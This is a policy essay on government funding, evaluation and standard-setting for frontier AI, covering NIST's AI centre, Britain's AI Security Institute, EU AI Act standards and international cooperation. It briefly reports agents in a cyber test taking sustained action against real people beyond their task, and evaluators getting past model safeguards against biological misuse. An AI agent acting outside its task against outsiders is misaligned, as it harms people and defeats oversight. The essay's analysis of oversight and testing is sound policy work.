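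In October the centre also published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which NIST wrote with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. It sets out ten voluntary practices for preventing and handling incidents in which an agent does something significant that nobody told it to do. Two of them, coordinating with affected outsiders and notifying the government, would have helped Services Australia. It also defines a "control incident" and a "near-miss". Without shared definitions, a developer that counted every near-miss would look more dangerous than one that counted only disasters.

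### What AISI does

AISI, the British institute, is larger. Its recruitment material has listed a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. By December 2025 it had tested over 30 advanced models and summarised the results in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It had found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested, but doing so was getting harder. For two models released six months apart, the time its experts needed to get past the safeguards against biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to more than seven hours. No single developer could have published that comparison, because it wouldn't have had its rivals' unreleased models.

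AISI also gives away its tools. In 2024 it released Inspect, free software for building and running tests of AI models, which other testing organisations now use. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced a guide, the Engineering Playbook, in July. It also reported that an international network of ten members, including the US, Japan, Kenya and the European Union, had finished its first joint guidance on evaluating AI.

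Testing dangerous abilities can itself be dangerous, so a public tester needs some of the same outside checks as a developer. In August 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people, well outside their task. It paused its riskiest cyber tests, restricted the agents' internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. According to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI could resume most of its testing by 1 October. Its prompt disclosure compares well with OpenAI's long delay in telling Australia about the Medicare breach.

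On 12 October, *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) set out the practices that the AI Security Institute (AISI) thinks developers most urgently need. AISI argues that AI progress has outpaced several methods of managing risk, especially because dangers now appear while companies are still developing a model. It plans to develop better methods with developers and other governments, and hopes these will later inform formal standards. It says it is "not seeking to mandate requirements".

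There are good reasons for this restraint. AISI relies on developers for access to unreleased models, and developers may share more with a scientific partner than with an inspector who can punish them. Engineers can also revise an informal practice much faster than ISO can revise a standard. But developers can ignore recommendations they dislike, and the companies whose models most need the work are the most likely to do so.

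*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) points out that these institutes combine technical staff with a public mandate. Unlike ISO, they don't depend on selling documents, so they can publish their test methods for free.

Few countries have a comparable team. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) reviewed public information on 24 countries and found that most had made more progress in setting up institutions than in technical evaluation. Fewer than 30 per cent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near-misses. The review was a project of the World Internet Conference, which is based in China. Its public sources may miss some of what governments do in private.

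### How much governments and charities spend

CAISI has very little money for its broad mandate. According to Federal Budget IQ, a budget newsletter, Congress directed NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement in the 2026 financial year, but only up to $10 million on CAISI. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants the centre to grow, estimates that a $10 million loan from a government technology fund, spread over two years, brings CAISI's total to about $15 million for the year.

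| Money | Amount | Comparable with CAISI's annual budget? |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, 2026 | About $15 million | – |
| AISI | £66 million a year (about $88 million) | Mostly, though AISI also funds outside research |
| All of NIST's AI research and measurement, 2026 | At least $55 million | Partly: it includes CAISI and much general AI work |
| National AI Research Resource, 2026 | $30 million in new money | No: computing and data for all kinds of AI research |
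| AISI's Alignment Project, a fund for outside researchers | £27 million by February 2026 | No: a total for grants, partly from companies |
| Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for technical safety research | About $40 million planned | No: one round of grants |
| Charitable giving for AI up to 2024 | About $1.5 billion | No: many years and every kind of AI project |

Only the British budget is directly comparable to CAISI's, and it is about six times as large. The last figure in the table, $1.5 billion, comes from *A NIST Foundation to Support the Agency’s AI Mandate*, a memo from the Federation of American Scientists. That amount includes donations to AI work of all kinds, not just safety.

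Developers' safety budgets don't belong in the table because companies don't count safety spending in the same way.

IFP estimates that CAISI needs $26 million a year for a minimal version of its work and $84 million to do everything the administration has asked of it. The White House requested $27 million for 2027, close to the minimal estimate. A House bill would provide $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will eventually need nearly $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. He proposed that amount in committee but withdrew the proposal because nobody could yet say exactly how much the work would cost.

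IFP says that the US would spend $850 million a year if it devoted the same share of its government budget to AI evaluation as Britain does. But Britain's £66 million is about 0.005 per cent of total UK public spending, which is roughly £1.35 trillion, and the same share of $7 trillion in US federal spending would be about $340 million. IFP may have used a narrower measure of the British budget. Either figure is far above what CAISI gets, but Britain's share is a poor measure of what the work needs, since a test costs about the same to write in a large country as in a small one.

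IFP also assumes that most tests will run for many years before they need major updates, so engineers can move on to other work once they have built the first set. Esposito and Zhang's account of how quickly benchmarks wear out suggests otherwise. Some security tests may last longer, but if CAISI has to keep rewriting the rest, $84 million could be too low.

### Does measurement research pay for itself?

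For decades, NIST has commissioned economists to study its measurement programmes. The economists usually ask companies what they would have done without the programme and how much that would have cost. They add up the savings over the years, reduce later savings to what they are worth today, and divide the total by the programme's cost.

Suppose NIST spends $5 million on a new test method, and 50 companies each save $100,000 a year for five years by using it, or $5 million a year in total. Discounted at 7 per cent a year, the five years of savings are worth $20.5 million today, or about $4.10 for each dollar NIST spent. If the companies would have developed a similar method themselves after two years, NIST can take credit for only the first two years of savings, which are worth $9 million, or about $1.80 per dollar.

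The published results are much more varied than that.

| NIST programme | Year of study | Benefits per dollar of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration of thermocouples, which measure temperature in factories | 1997 | $3 |
| Reference samples for cholesterol tests | 2000 | $4.50 |
| Reference samples for sulphur in coal and oil | 2000 | $113 |
| Data Encryption Standard | 2001 | $58 to $145 |
| Advanced Encryption Standard | 2018 | $29 to $1,976 |

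The sulphur figure is plausible because companies buy so much fuel that a slightly wrong reading can cost a power station a lot of money, while the reference samples are cheap. The range for the Advanced Encryption Standard depends heavily on extrapolation. The economists got $29 from the benefits that surveyed organisations reported, and $1,976 when they extended the results to the whole American economy.

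These studies probably exaggerate how well the average programme does. NIST chose which programmes to examine, and it had good reason to choose successful ones, whose effects are easier to trace. Suppose an agency funds 20 programmes at $5 million each, and two of them bring $100 million of benefits each while the other 18 bring nothing. An economist who studies only the two successes will report $20 of benefits per dollar, but the whole portfolio returned $2 per dollar, which is still a good investment. Companies that get a free service may also overstate how much they would lose without it.

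The results apply best to AI where many companies need the same long-lasting method. A shared definition of an agent incident might stay useful for years, but a set of test questions is closer to the two-year case in the example because it soon becomes too easy for new models. However, surveys of users count only what users save. They would leave out the benefit to a hospital that avoided an attack because a developer found a fault in time, and such benefits may be most of the value of AI safety tests.

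NIST's tests of face recognition are a closer precedent, since the technology is a form of AI. Developers submit their software voluntarily, and NIST ranks it by accuracy for people of different ages, sexes and races. In 2018 NIST reported that the best software failed to find a matching photograph in 0.2 per cent of searches, compared with 4 per cent in 2014. Most of that improvement came from better machine learning rather than from NIST's tests. But in 2019 the agency found that many programs wrongly matched two people 10 to 100 times as often when the faces were Asian or African American as when they were white. Few vendors would have paid to publish that finding, which showed buyers both the problem and that some programs did much better than others.

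### Does public research money replace private money?

A grant achieves little if a company would have paid for the same research. Economists disagree about how often this happens. In a 2000 review, Paul David, Bronwyn Hall and Andrew Toole found that about a third of the studies they examined reported that public money replaced private money.

"The Intellectual Spoils of War?", by Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen, provides some of the best later evidence. It compares government and company research spending across industries in OECD countries, a group of mostly rich nations, and also uses data on individual French companies. A simple comparison could mislead, because governments may favour industries that are already growing. The paper therefore uses changes in military research budgets, which often rise or fall because of wars and politics. When American defence research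 grew after the September 2001 attacks, for example, aerospace companies received more money for reasons that had little to do with how promising their ideas were.

They found that a 10 per cent increase in government-funded research led companies to increase their own research spending by about 5 or 6 per cent, and that productivity also rose. In an industry where the government pays for $10 million of research and companies pay for $90 million, an extra $1 million from the government would lead companies to spend about $5 million more.

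Applying that percentage to AI would give absurd results. If the government spent $100 million on AI research and companies spent $10 billion, an extra $10 million of public money would supposedly lead companies to spend over $500 million more. The mechanism also differs, because a company that does military research often hopes to sell the resulting aircraft to the same government, while a developer that learns how to stop its agents from attacking strangers has no such customer.

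A shortage of researchers can also limit how much additional research public money produces. In 1998 the economist Austan Goolsbee found that much of the increase in American government research spending went into higher pay for scientists and engineers, and concluded that earlier estimates of its effect might be 30 to 50 per cent too high. Moretti and colleagues found that employment in research rose as well as pay, which suggests that defence spending did produce some additional research. The pool of experts in AI safety is much smaller, at least in the short run. If a public laboratory hires one from a developer, the country gains an independent researcher without increasing the total amount of research. Grants that train new people avoid this problem but take longer.

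Small grants can attract private money when they show that an idea works. Sabrina Howell compared small energy companies that narrowly won a grant from the US Department of Energy with those that narrowly missed one. A first grant of about $150,000 raised a company's chance of later getting venture capital from about 10 to 19 per cent. Later grants of up to $1 million made little difference. A similar grant might help a start-up that builds tools for testing AI, but it is less likely to attract investors to research that will never lead to a product.

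The risk that public money will replace private money therefore depends mainly on what it funds. A grant for reducing invented facts and coding errors may save developers money they would have spent anyway, while public money for tests of harm to outsiders is more likely to fund work that would not otherwise be done. Robusto argues in *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity* that NIST does work that no individual firm has an incentive to do, and notes that over 90 organisations, including OpenAI, supported a larger budget for it. Companies would also support a subsidy for work they would otherwise pay for themselves, so their support doesn't settle whether NIST's work would be done without public money.

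### A foundation to raise private money

FAS wants Congress to create a NIST foundation, a charity separate from the agency that could raise private donations and spend them more quickly than government purchasing rules allow. It could pay for rapid tests of a new model, prizes for better benchmarks, or fellowships that bring experts into the agency. The Expanding Partnerships for Innovation and Competitiveness (EPIC) Act, which IFP supports, would create the foundation. Members of Congress introduced the bill in 2024 and again in the following Congress.

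Other agencies already have such charities. Langevin (2024) reports in *NIST Needs an Independent Foundation to Support its Role* that the foundation for the National Institutes of Health (NIH) has raised $1.2 billion and the one for agricultural research $124 million. Langevin gives $1.6 billion for the foundation for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but the figure in the FAS memo is $2.2 billion, although both sources date from 2024 and Langevin also works at FAS. These totals cover up to three decades of fundraising, and donors may be more willing to give to fight disease than to support measurement science.

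Donors may also want something in return. The National Football League promised the NIH's foundation $30 million for research on subjects including brain injuries. When the NIH chose a researcher who had criticised the league to lead a $16 million study, the league objected, and the NIH ended up funding the study with its own money. The league denied that it had tried to interfere.

A NIST foundation would face a worse version of this problem if AI developers were its main donors, since CAISI would be testing their models. FAS recommends that the foundation name all its donors and give them no say over projects. Those rules would expose an improper donation, but CAISI could still worry about losing next year's donations. It would be safer to use developers' money for fellowships and general research, and to pay for tests of their models from taxes or a compulsory levy.

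### Standards with federal force

Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wants a much stronger public role. The committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026), published on 7 October, calls for NIST to develop enforceable standards for AI systems that could cause a catastrophe. The standards would cover cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control and AI systems that improve themselves. A developer couldn't release a covered model until an independent audit confirmed that it met the standards. The framework also includes public-private partnerships and specialised standards for open-source models.

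The framework would supply the penalty that the voluntary plans lack. But it depends on NIST being able to write measurable standards for dangers such as loss of control, for which researchers don't yet have reliable tests. Companies now show NIST their problems partly because it can't punish them, and they might become more guarded if its findings could keep a model off the market. Congress could reduce that risk by having NIST write the standards and another agency enforce them.

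*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a similar scheme, with hazard levels like those for nuclear sites and biological laboratories. NIST, the national laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies would publish the levels and the safeguards for each within six months, and independent examiners would work inside the companies. The comparison with biological laboratories is useful, but their levels rest on long experience of how particular germs spread, and six months is very little time to develop equivalent levels for AI.

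A Senate bill, S.3952, is more modest. According to an unofficial summary on congress.wiki, it would establish the AI centre in law, create sites for testing AI systems and offer research prizes. Its standards would stay voluntary. It would also let NIST keep its special powers to hire technical experts until 2035, which may matter as much as the money.

### Public employees or funded outsiders?

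Hiring experts is expensive for a government, but going without them would cost it much more. IFP assumes a typical salary of $195,200, or about $350,000 per person including overheads. At that rate, CAISI's $15 million would pay for about 43 people, leaving nothing for computing. Developers can pay far more. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Obernolte's committee that the government should recruit talented people for "tours of duty" of a few years in public service.

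Britain has shown that a government can compete for technical staff. According to a comment on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website about the EU's AI law, AISI pays them well above normal government rates, hires quickly and sends recruiters to California. It has attracted people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Staff hired from developers may later return to them, so an institute needs rules about who can test a former or future employer's models.

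The government could instead pay universities, non-profits and companies to do the work. This suits exploratory research, because several independent groups will try more approaches than one office, and the government can stop funding the ones that fail. IFP accepts that outsiders can do much of the research on hidden flaws in models and resistance to attack, but sets aside only a tenth of its proposed staff and overhead costs for contracts and grants. That seems low for research at such an early stage.

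Outsiders are a poor substitute for public bodies where the work involves secrets or official decisions. A university group can't easily test a model against classified information about weapons. Partly for this reason, FAS's *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a larger centre with its own high-security computers. A government also needs some of its own experts to choose the outsiders, since an official who can't tell a good test from a bad one has to trust the applicant's description of it.

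Independence is a problem with either choice, because an outside evaluator that depends on developers for access may hesitate to offend them, and a public employee may hesitate to offend a minister. The repeat checks in the Gujarat experiment suggest a way to use both. CAISI could pay outside groups to run most tests and have its own staff repeat a random tenth of them. For 100 tests a year, a small team could manage the ten repeats, and no outside group would know in advance which of its results would be checked.

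## What can go wrong when government steps in?

Government can't always improve on a market that fails. Suppose careless testing by AI developers does $30 million of damage a year to people who aren't their customers. A compulsory test would prevent $10 million of that damage but cost developers $15 million to run. The damage is a market failure, but the rule would leave society $5 million worse off. Economists call it government failure when public action does no better than the market, or does worse.

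For this reason, Chan and colleagues (2019) wanted evidence both that the market was failing and that government could do better. *The Government at the Standards Bazaar* (Baird, 2007) set out a procedure based on a similar idea. Government could act at once if a critical public interest, such as national security, depended on a standard. In less critical cases, officials would first have to show that the lack of a standard was blocking an important public goal and that industry had had a reasonable time to write one. They would then try incentives, and then the government's power as a large customer, before making anything compulsory.

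Baird wrote the article while consulting for Microsoft, which had commercial reasons to oppose government-mandated file formats. The article also covers only standards that let information technology products work together, which companies are good at writing. But one of its warnings applies more widely. Baird thought the risk of government failure was greatest in young, fast-changing markets, because officials know less about them than companies do.

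### The blind giant

Baird's warning resembles an argument that Chan and colleagues borrowed from the economist Paul David. In a 1987 essay, David called governments "blind giants" because they have the most power over a new technology when they know least about it. He spent much of his career arguing that "history matters" in economics, as Guinnane and Wright recount in *Paul A. David*, and he was interested in how small early events can decide which technology wins.

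Suppose ten companies use protocol A and eight use protocol B. If the government buys five systems that use B, it may tip the whole market toward B. If, a few years later, 10,000 companies use A and 2,000 use B, the same purchase would make no difference. By then, officials may know that B is better, but they can no longer shift the market cheaply. If they had backed the wrong protocol at the start, they would have left its users with equipment nobody supports. David called such users "angry orphans".

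Europe's experience with mobile phones and television shows that choosing a standard early can succeed or fail. According to Cabral and Kretschmer, the European Commission was mainly concerned with setting standards early in both industries. For mobile phones, European countries agreed in 1987 on a digital system called GSM, which spread around the world. For television, a 1986 European directive required satellite broadcasters to use a family of analogue formats that was meant to lead to high-definition pictures. Europe abandoned this plan in 1993, after digital television had overtaken it. The United States had let companies submit competing designs for high-definition television, and in 1990 one of them proposed an all-digital system.

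David still saw a role for government. He suggested that it could use its early power to keep a market from committing to one design too soon, for example by supporting a design that was falling behind until people knew more about it and its rival. For AI, that might mean funding several ways of testing agents without requiring any of them yet.

### Paying to find out

A mandate relies on what officials already know, whereas research and testing can teach them more. Suppose two tests have been proposed to detect AI agents that break into other people's computers. One would prevent $100 million of harm and the other only $20 million, but nobody knows which is which. If the government picks one at random and makes it compulsory, it can expect to prevent $60 million of harm.

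Now suppose the government could spend $10 million on a one-year trial that has a 90 per cent chance of identifying the better test. It could then expect to prevent $92 million of harm, or $82 million after paying for the trial. That is $22 million more than it could expect from choosing immediately, so the trial is worthwhile if the year's delay does less than $22 million of damage. If agents are already causing more damage than that each year, the government should require one of the tests now and replace it later if necessary.

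The blind giant argument is therefore weaker against funding research than against mandating a standard. Officials may still back the wrong researchers, but they can fund several groups at once. A failed project also costs little more than its grant, while a bad mandate imposes costs on every company that has to follow it.

Public tests fall somewhere in between. A government laboratory learns from running a test, and it can drop a bad one. But if buyers and regulators start relying on the scores, developers will train their models to do well on them, and the test will become hard to drop, even though it is voluntary. The laboratory can reduce this risk by using several tests and announcing in advance when it will review each one.

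### Capture, elections and pay

Even officials who know what to do may not do it. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries often obtain the regulation they want, a problem now called regulatory capture. Suppose a weak safety rule saves five developers $20 million a year each and costs 100 million people $2 a year each. The public loses $200 million a year and the developers gain $100 million, so the rule is bad. But each developer has good reason to hire lobbyists to defend it, while few people would take the time to oppose it to save $2.

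Capture can happen without bribery or bad faith, because an official who has only companies to explain a technical problem will tend to see it as they do. Governments can counter this by paying for other points of view. The European Commission gives a total of about €4.2 million a year to four organisations representing consumers, workers, environmental groups and small businesses, for work on standards of all kinds. The funding has brought some influence, since the small-business organisation leads the working group that drafts several of the main European AI standards.

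Elections can also change what a public body is for. The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute to study risks to national security, public safety and individual rights. In June 2025, the Trump administration turned the institute into CAISI and directed it toward demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The administration also told CAISI to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. Britain had made a similar change that February, when it renamed its institute and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

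Voters are entitled to change a government's priorities, and much of the testing for cyber and biological dangers continued in both countries. But repeated changes disrupt slow research. If there is a one-in-five chance each year that a new minister will redirect a programme, a five-year project has only about a one-in-three chance of finishing as planned. Private laboratories change direction too, but governments are supposed to fund the long projects that companies avoid.

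Low pay makes both problems worse, because an agency that can't match developers' salaries may lose its experts after a year or two. Those who remain will depend more on companies' explanations and find it harder to keep projects going when the minister changes. The EU seems to have worried about this. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, calls on the Commission to give its AI Office enough permanent staff with technical expertise.

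### How the EU's harmonised standards work

The EU's AI Act is the largest test so far of whether a government can regulate AI without having all the technical knowledge itself. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* explains that the Act, unlike earlier European laws on digital technology, borrows from product safety rules. Since 1985 the EU has often put only the "essential requirements" for a product into law and left the technical details to private standards bodies.

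Take a company that sells software for ranking job applicants. The Act classes this as a high-risk use and requires an appropriate level of accuracy, but doesn't specify a score or a test. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) points out that companies can't tell from the law alone what terms such as "risk management" require of them. Harmonised standards are supposed to tell them, and each standard goes through five steps:

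1. **Request.** The Commission asks the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for a standard. For the AI Act it has requested standards in ten areas, which European Commission's *General FAQ* lists. They include data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.
2. **Drafting.** Experts in their joint committee, JTC 21, write the text. Seven Commission officials are registered as observers and can explain the law, but they don't vote or draft.
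3. **Comment and vote.** National standards bodies collect comments on the draft in a public stage called the Enquiry. They normally hold a formal vote afterwards.
4. **Assessment.** The Commission checks whether the standard covers the legal requirements. Its checklist also asks for clear wording and for tests that give reproducible results.
5. **Citation.** If the standard passes, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws.

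Citation gives the standard its legal force, called the "presumption of conformity". If authorities think a product made to the standard breaks the rules the standard covers, they have to prove it. The software company could comply without the standard, but would then have to make its own case that its accuracy was appropriate.

This arrangement is a reasonable answer to the blind giant problem, because legislators only have to decide what they want to protect. If a cited standard proves inadequate, the European Parliament or a member state can object, and the Commission can withdraw the reference. But the Commission can't order JTC 21 to finish its work, and it says it has no power to interfere in a standard's technical content as long as the standard meets the legal requirements.

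Some of the missing details are legal and political rather than technical. Suppose the software wrongly rejects 10 per cent of qualified men and 15 per cent of qualified women. Engineers can measure the five-point gap, but they have no special authority to decide whether it is acceptable. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, found that neither the Act nor the standards were likely to resolve such questions.

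### How the deadlines slipped

JTC 21 missed its first deadline, and then its second. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, records both.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests the standards, due by April 2025 |
| August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| June 2025 | The Commission updates its request, with a deadline of August 2025 |
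| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC adopt emergency measures and aim for the end of 2026 |
| July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt the first standard, and the EU postpones the high-risk duties |
| October 2026 | The Commission cites the first standard |
| 2 December 2027 | New start date for duties on uses such as hiring and law enforcement |
| 2 August 2028 | New start date for duties on AI in regulated products, such as machinery |

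Euronews (2025) reported in April that the standards bodies expected their work to run into 2026. That left companies little time, because the duties on uses such as hiring were due to start in August 2026.

The emergency measures cut out part of the usual process. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that a small group of experts would finish the six drafts that were furthest behind. If a draft passed its Enquiry, the standards bodies would skip the formal vote and leave any comments for the next edition. According to the law firm CMS, several members of the technical committee warned that this could undermine consensus. A mistake that a company or consumer group found during the Enquiry might still be published.

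The standards bodies still couldn't finish in time, so the EU changed the law. The Digital Omnibus on AI, dated 8 July 2026, postponed the duties on hiring software and similar systems by 16 months and those on AI in regulated products by a year. It attributes the delay to missing standards and guidance, and to member states that were slow to set up enforcement authorities.

Some people will lose protection for longer than 16 months. Under the Omnibus, a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin can stay on sale without meeting them unless its design changes significantly. A hiring program first sold in November 2027 could therefore avoid duties it would have had to meet under the original timetable.

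Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Omnibus only postponed the deadline. Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes to it are mostly cosmetic. People who want strict rules can make a similar complaint, since a later deadline doesn't establish how to test a hiring program.

EN 18286, on quality management, was the first standard to emerge. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology rules, records that the standards bodies adopted it on 12 July and that it took legal effect on 14 October, after the Commission cited it. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) exaggerates in claiming that the standard "changes everything", because EN 18286 covers how a company organises and documents its work, not how accurate its product must be.

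In late October, the research service reported that all the other standards were still in development. The draft in CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) had gone out for comment in May. At the start of December, the company with the hiring software had a cited standard for its paperwork but was still waiting for standards on accuracy, data quality and human oversight.

### Who or what caused the delay?

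One explanation, according to a post on the Substack newsletter adamleonsmith, is that the EU wanted standards in areas with no established state of the art. The Commission also made its first request for standards more than a year before the Act was final, so the experts started work while the law was still changing.

But this doesn't explain why even the quality management standard was late. Companies have used formal quality management systems for decades, and ISO/IEC 42001 already existed. The European version still took 41 months from request to citation and arrived 18 months after the original deadline.

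The EU couldn't simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001 because the Commission had found it unsuitable. ISO defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, usually on an organisation's own objectives, while the AI Act is concerned with harm to people. A company could manage the risk of losing customers well and still sell software that treats job applicants unfairly.

The second explanation, slow consensus, accounts for more of the delay to EN 18286. JTC 21 has hundreds of experts from 35 countries, according to AI Standards Hub. The Substack post gives examples of earlier delays, including a European cement standard that has been under revision for more than a decade. Engineers understand cement far better than AI, so scientific uncertainty can't be the only problem. When about a dozen officials reviewed all the AI drafts in February 2025, they found faults in how detailed the requirements were, how the standards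 fitted together and what each one covered. Most of these sound more like drafting and coordination problems than gaps in the science.

The third explanation is that companies stalled. They had a motive, since a company that expects to spend €3 million a year on the new duties saves €4 million if those duties start 16 months late. Bitkom, a German industry association, complained in *Creating Competitive AI Act Standards* that the standards were coming too slowly and asked for 24 more months. Simcoe's study of internet standards also found that committees took longer when more of their participants came from companies.

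A motive to delay doesn't prove that companies deliberately held up JTC 21, and no public evidence shows that they did. In Simcoe's study, companies slowed agreement by competing with one another, whether or not they wanted a delay. Late standards also hurt companies that have to design products without knowing the rules.

Such evidence would be hard to find because the code of conduct forbids participants to reveal who said what without permission, and the Commission says its officials can see only which national body appointed each expert, not who employs them. Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, that a few large companies dominate the work. The Commission replied that, according to a questionnaire, more than half of the experts are independent or come from civil society groups, public authorities or academia.

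Public minutes and employers' names would be more useful than a headcount, which wouldn't settle the dispute because a company that pays five engineers to work on standards full time may have more influence than 20 volunteers who attend when they can. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness on 27 November, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The Commission had earlier argued that releasing working documents would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests, since they earn money by selling standards.

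Missing science and slow consensus explain the known facts better than stalling does. Legislators made both problems worse by setting the date the duties would take effect before they knew whether the standards would be ready. The Act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" if the standards bodies fail, but the Commission told the Ombudsman it had no plans to do so at that stage. It might have struggled anyway, because its officials couldn't supply the missing science either.

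In November 2025 the Commission proposed that the duties begin only after it had confirmed that standards or other guidance were ready, and no later than the two dates now in law. That would have protected companies from having to follow unclear rules, but it would also have rewarded them for delay. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates, which remove that reward as long as companies believe the dates won't move again.

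### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

The EU used a faster method for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. The Commission's AI Office appointed independent experts to write a Code of Practice instead of asking a standards body to reach consensus. The experts took comments from about 1,000 participants, including developers, academics and campaign groups, but wrote the text themselves. Work began in September 2024 and finished in July 2025, about ten weeks after the deadline.

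The Code's safety chapter applies to the most capable models. A developer that signs it agrees to assess risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, use outside evaluators in many cases, and report serious incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign at all.

| | Harmonised standards | Code of Practice |
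|---|---|---|
| Applies to | High-risk AI systems | General-purpose models |
| Who writes it | Experts from national standards bodies | Experts the AI Office appointed |
| How they decide | Consensus and comments from national bodies | Appointed experts decide after consultation |
| Time taken | 41 months for the first one | About 10 months |
| Legal benefit | Presumption of conformity | A recognised way to show compliance, but no presumption |

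The comparison makes the Code look better than it should, because the Code was easier to write. It covers a few large companies, while the standards must work for thousands of different products. The Code also leaves much of the hard part to developers, who have to use state-of-the-art evaluations but can often choose which ones. A harmonised standard that required companies to use the best available test would be quick to write but wouldn't help a maker of hiring software very much.

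Still, the Code shows that a public body can get useful rules written quickly when it chooses the authors and doesn't need every interested party to agree. The Commission can also screen these authors for conflicts of interest, but it told the Ombudsman that applying the same screening rules to JTC 21 would exclude AI companies and the expertise the committee needs.

Industry can still influence a code when a public body appoints its drafters. Corporate Europe Observatory complained that developers of general-purpose models had better access to the Code's drafters than other participants did. Developers could also threaten not to sign, and Meta eventually refused. But no company had a vote or could block publication by withholding its agreement.

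The Code is meant to serve only until harmonised standards for general-purpose models exist. By October 2026 the Commission hadn't requested any. Given how the high-risk standards have gone, it may be sensible to wait until researchers have better tests, though companies that follow the Code will have less legal certainty in the meantime.

### Why governments free ride too

Governments, like companies, can neglect safety research because much of the benefit goes to someone else. If British taxpayers fund research that finds a reliable way to detect deception in AI models, Canadians can benefit from it without paying for the work.

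Suppose a $40 million testing programme would prevent $50 million of harm in one large country and $5 million in each of ten small ones. The large country will pay for it alone, and the small ones can benefit for free. Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser described this pattern in military alliances in 1966, arguing that large members tend to pay more than their share of the cost.

If the programme cost $80 million, it would still be worthwhile, since it would prevent $100 million of harm in total. But the large country would gain only $50 million, so it would no longer pay for the programme alone. The programme would go ahead only if some of the small countries contributed, and each would prefer the others to pay.

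Governments have reasons to pay for some of their own research. They can't get every classified finding from an ally, and they need local experts to understand the findings they do get. A test in English may also miss failures in Swahili. These reasons reduce free riding, but they encourage a country to build tests for its own needs more than tests everyone could use.

The international network of government AI institutes is an attempt to share this work. In a joint exercise published in 2025, members tested two models in ten languages. This suited cooperation because each country contributed knowledge of languages that the others would have found hard to supply. The network's joint guidance on evaluation, finished in 2026, should also help members compare results. But written guidance costs much less than years of research into new tests, so neither project shows that governments will share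 large costs.

### The Paris declaration

On 9 November 2026, the governments of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands made a broader promise in Paris, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). Ten companies also signed, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral AI, as did several civil society organisations.

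The signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating advanced models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards and tools. They agreed to publish their non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold test methods and results. They also recognised that the international network could help make results easier to compare.

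Publishing in a common format would free up money without anyone increasing their spending. If six governments each planned to spend $2 million on the same test, one could build it and the other five could spend their combined $10 million on something else. But the commitment on evaluation doesn't specify when the repository will open, who will run it or how much anyone will pay, so a government could sign, contribute nothing and use everyone else's tests.

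Another problem is that the United States, Britain and China did not sign the declaration, although it remains open to new signatories. The US and China are home to most of the leading developers, and the US and Britain have two of the most experienced government testing teams. The US and Britain both belong to the international network, so they can still cooperate there, but the Paris signatories can't count on their money or staff for the repository.

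A public repository is also limited because developers could train their models on any test questions it contained. Governments could publish their methods there and exchange the secret questions privately. If ten institutes each built one $5 million test and shared it only with others that had done the same, each would get ten tests for $5 million. Institutes would have a reason to pay their share, because any that contributed nothing would get none of the secret questions.
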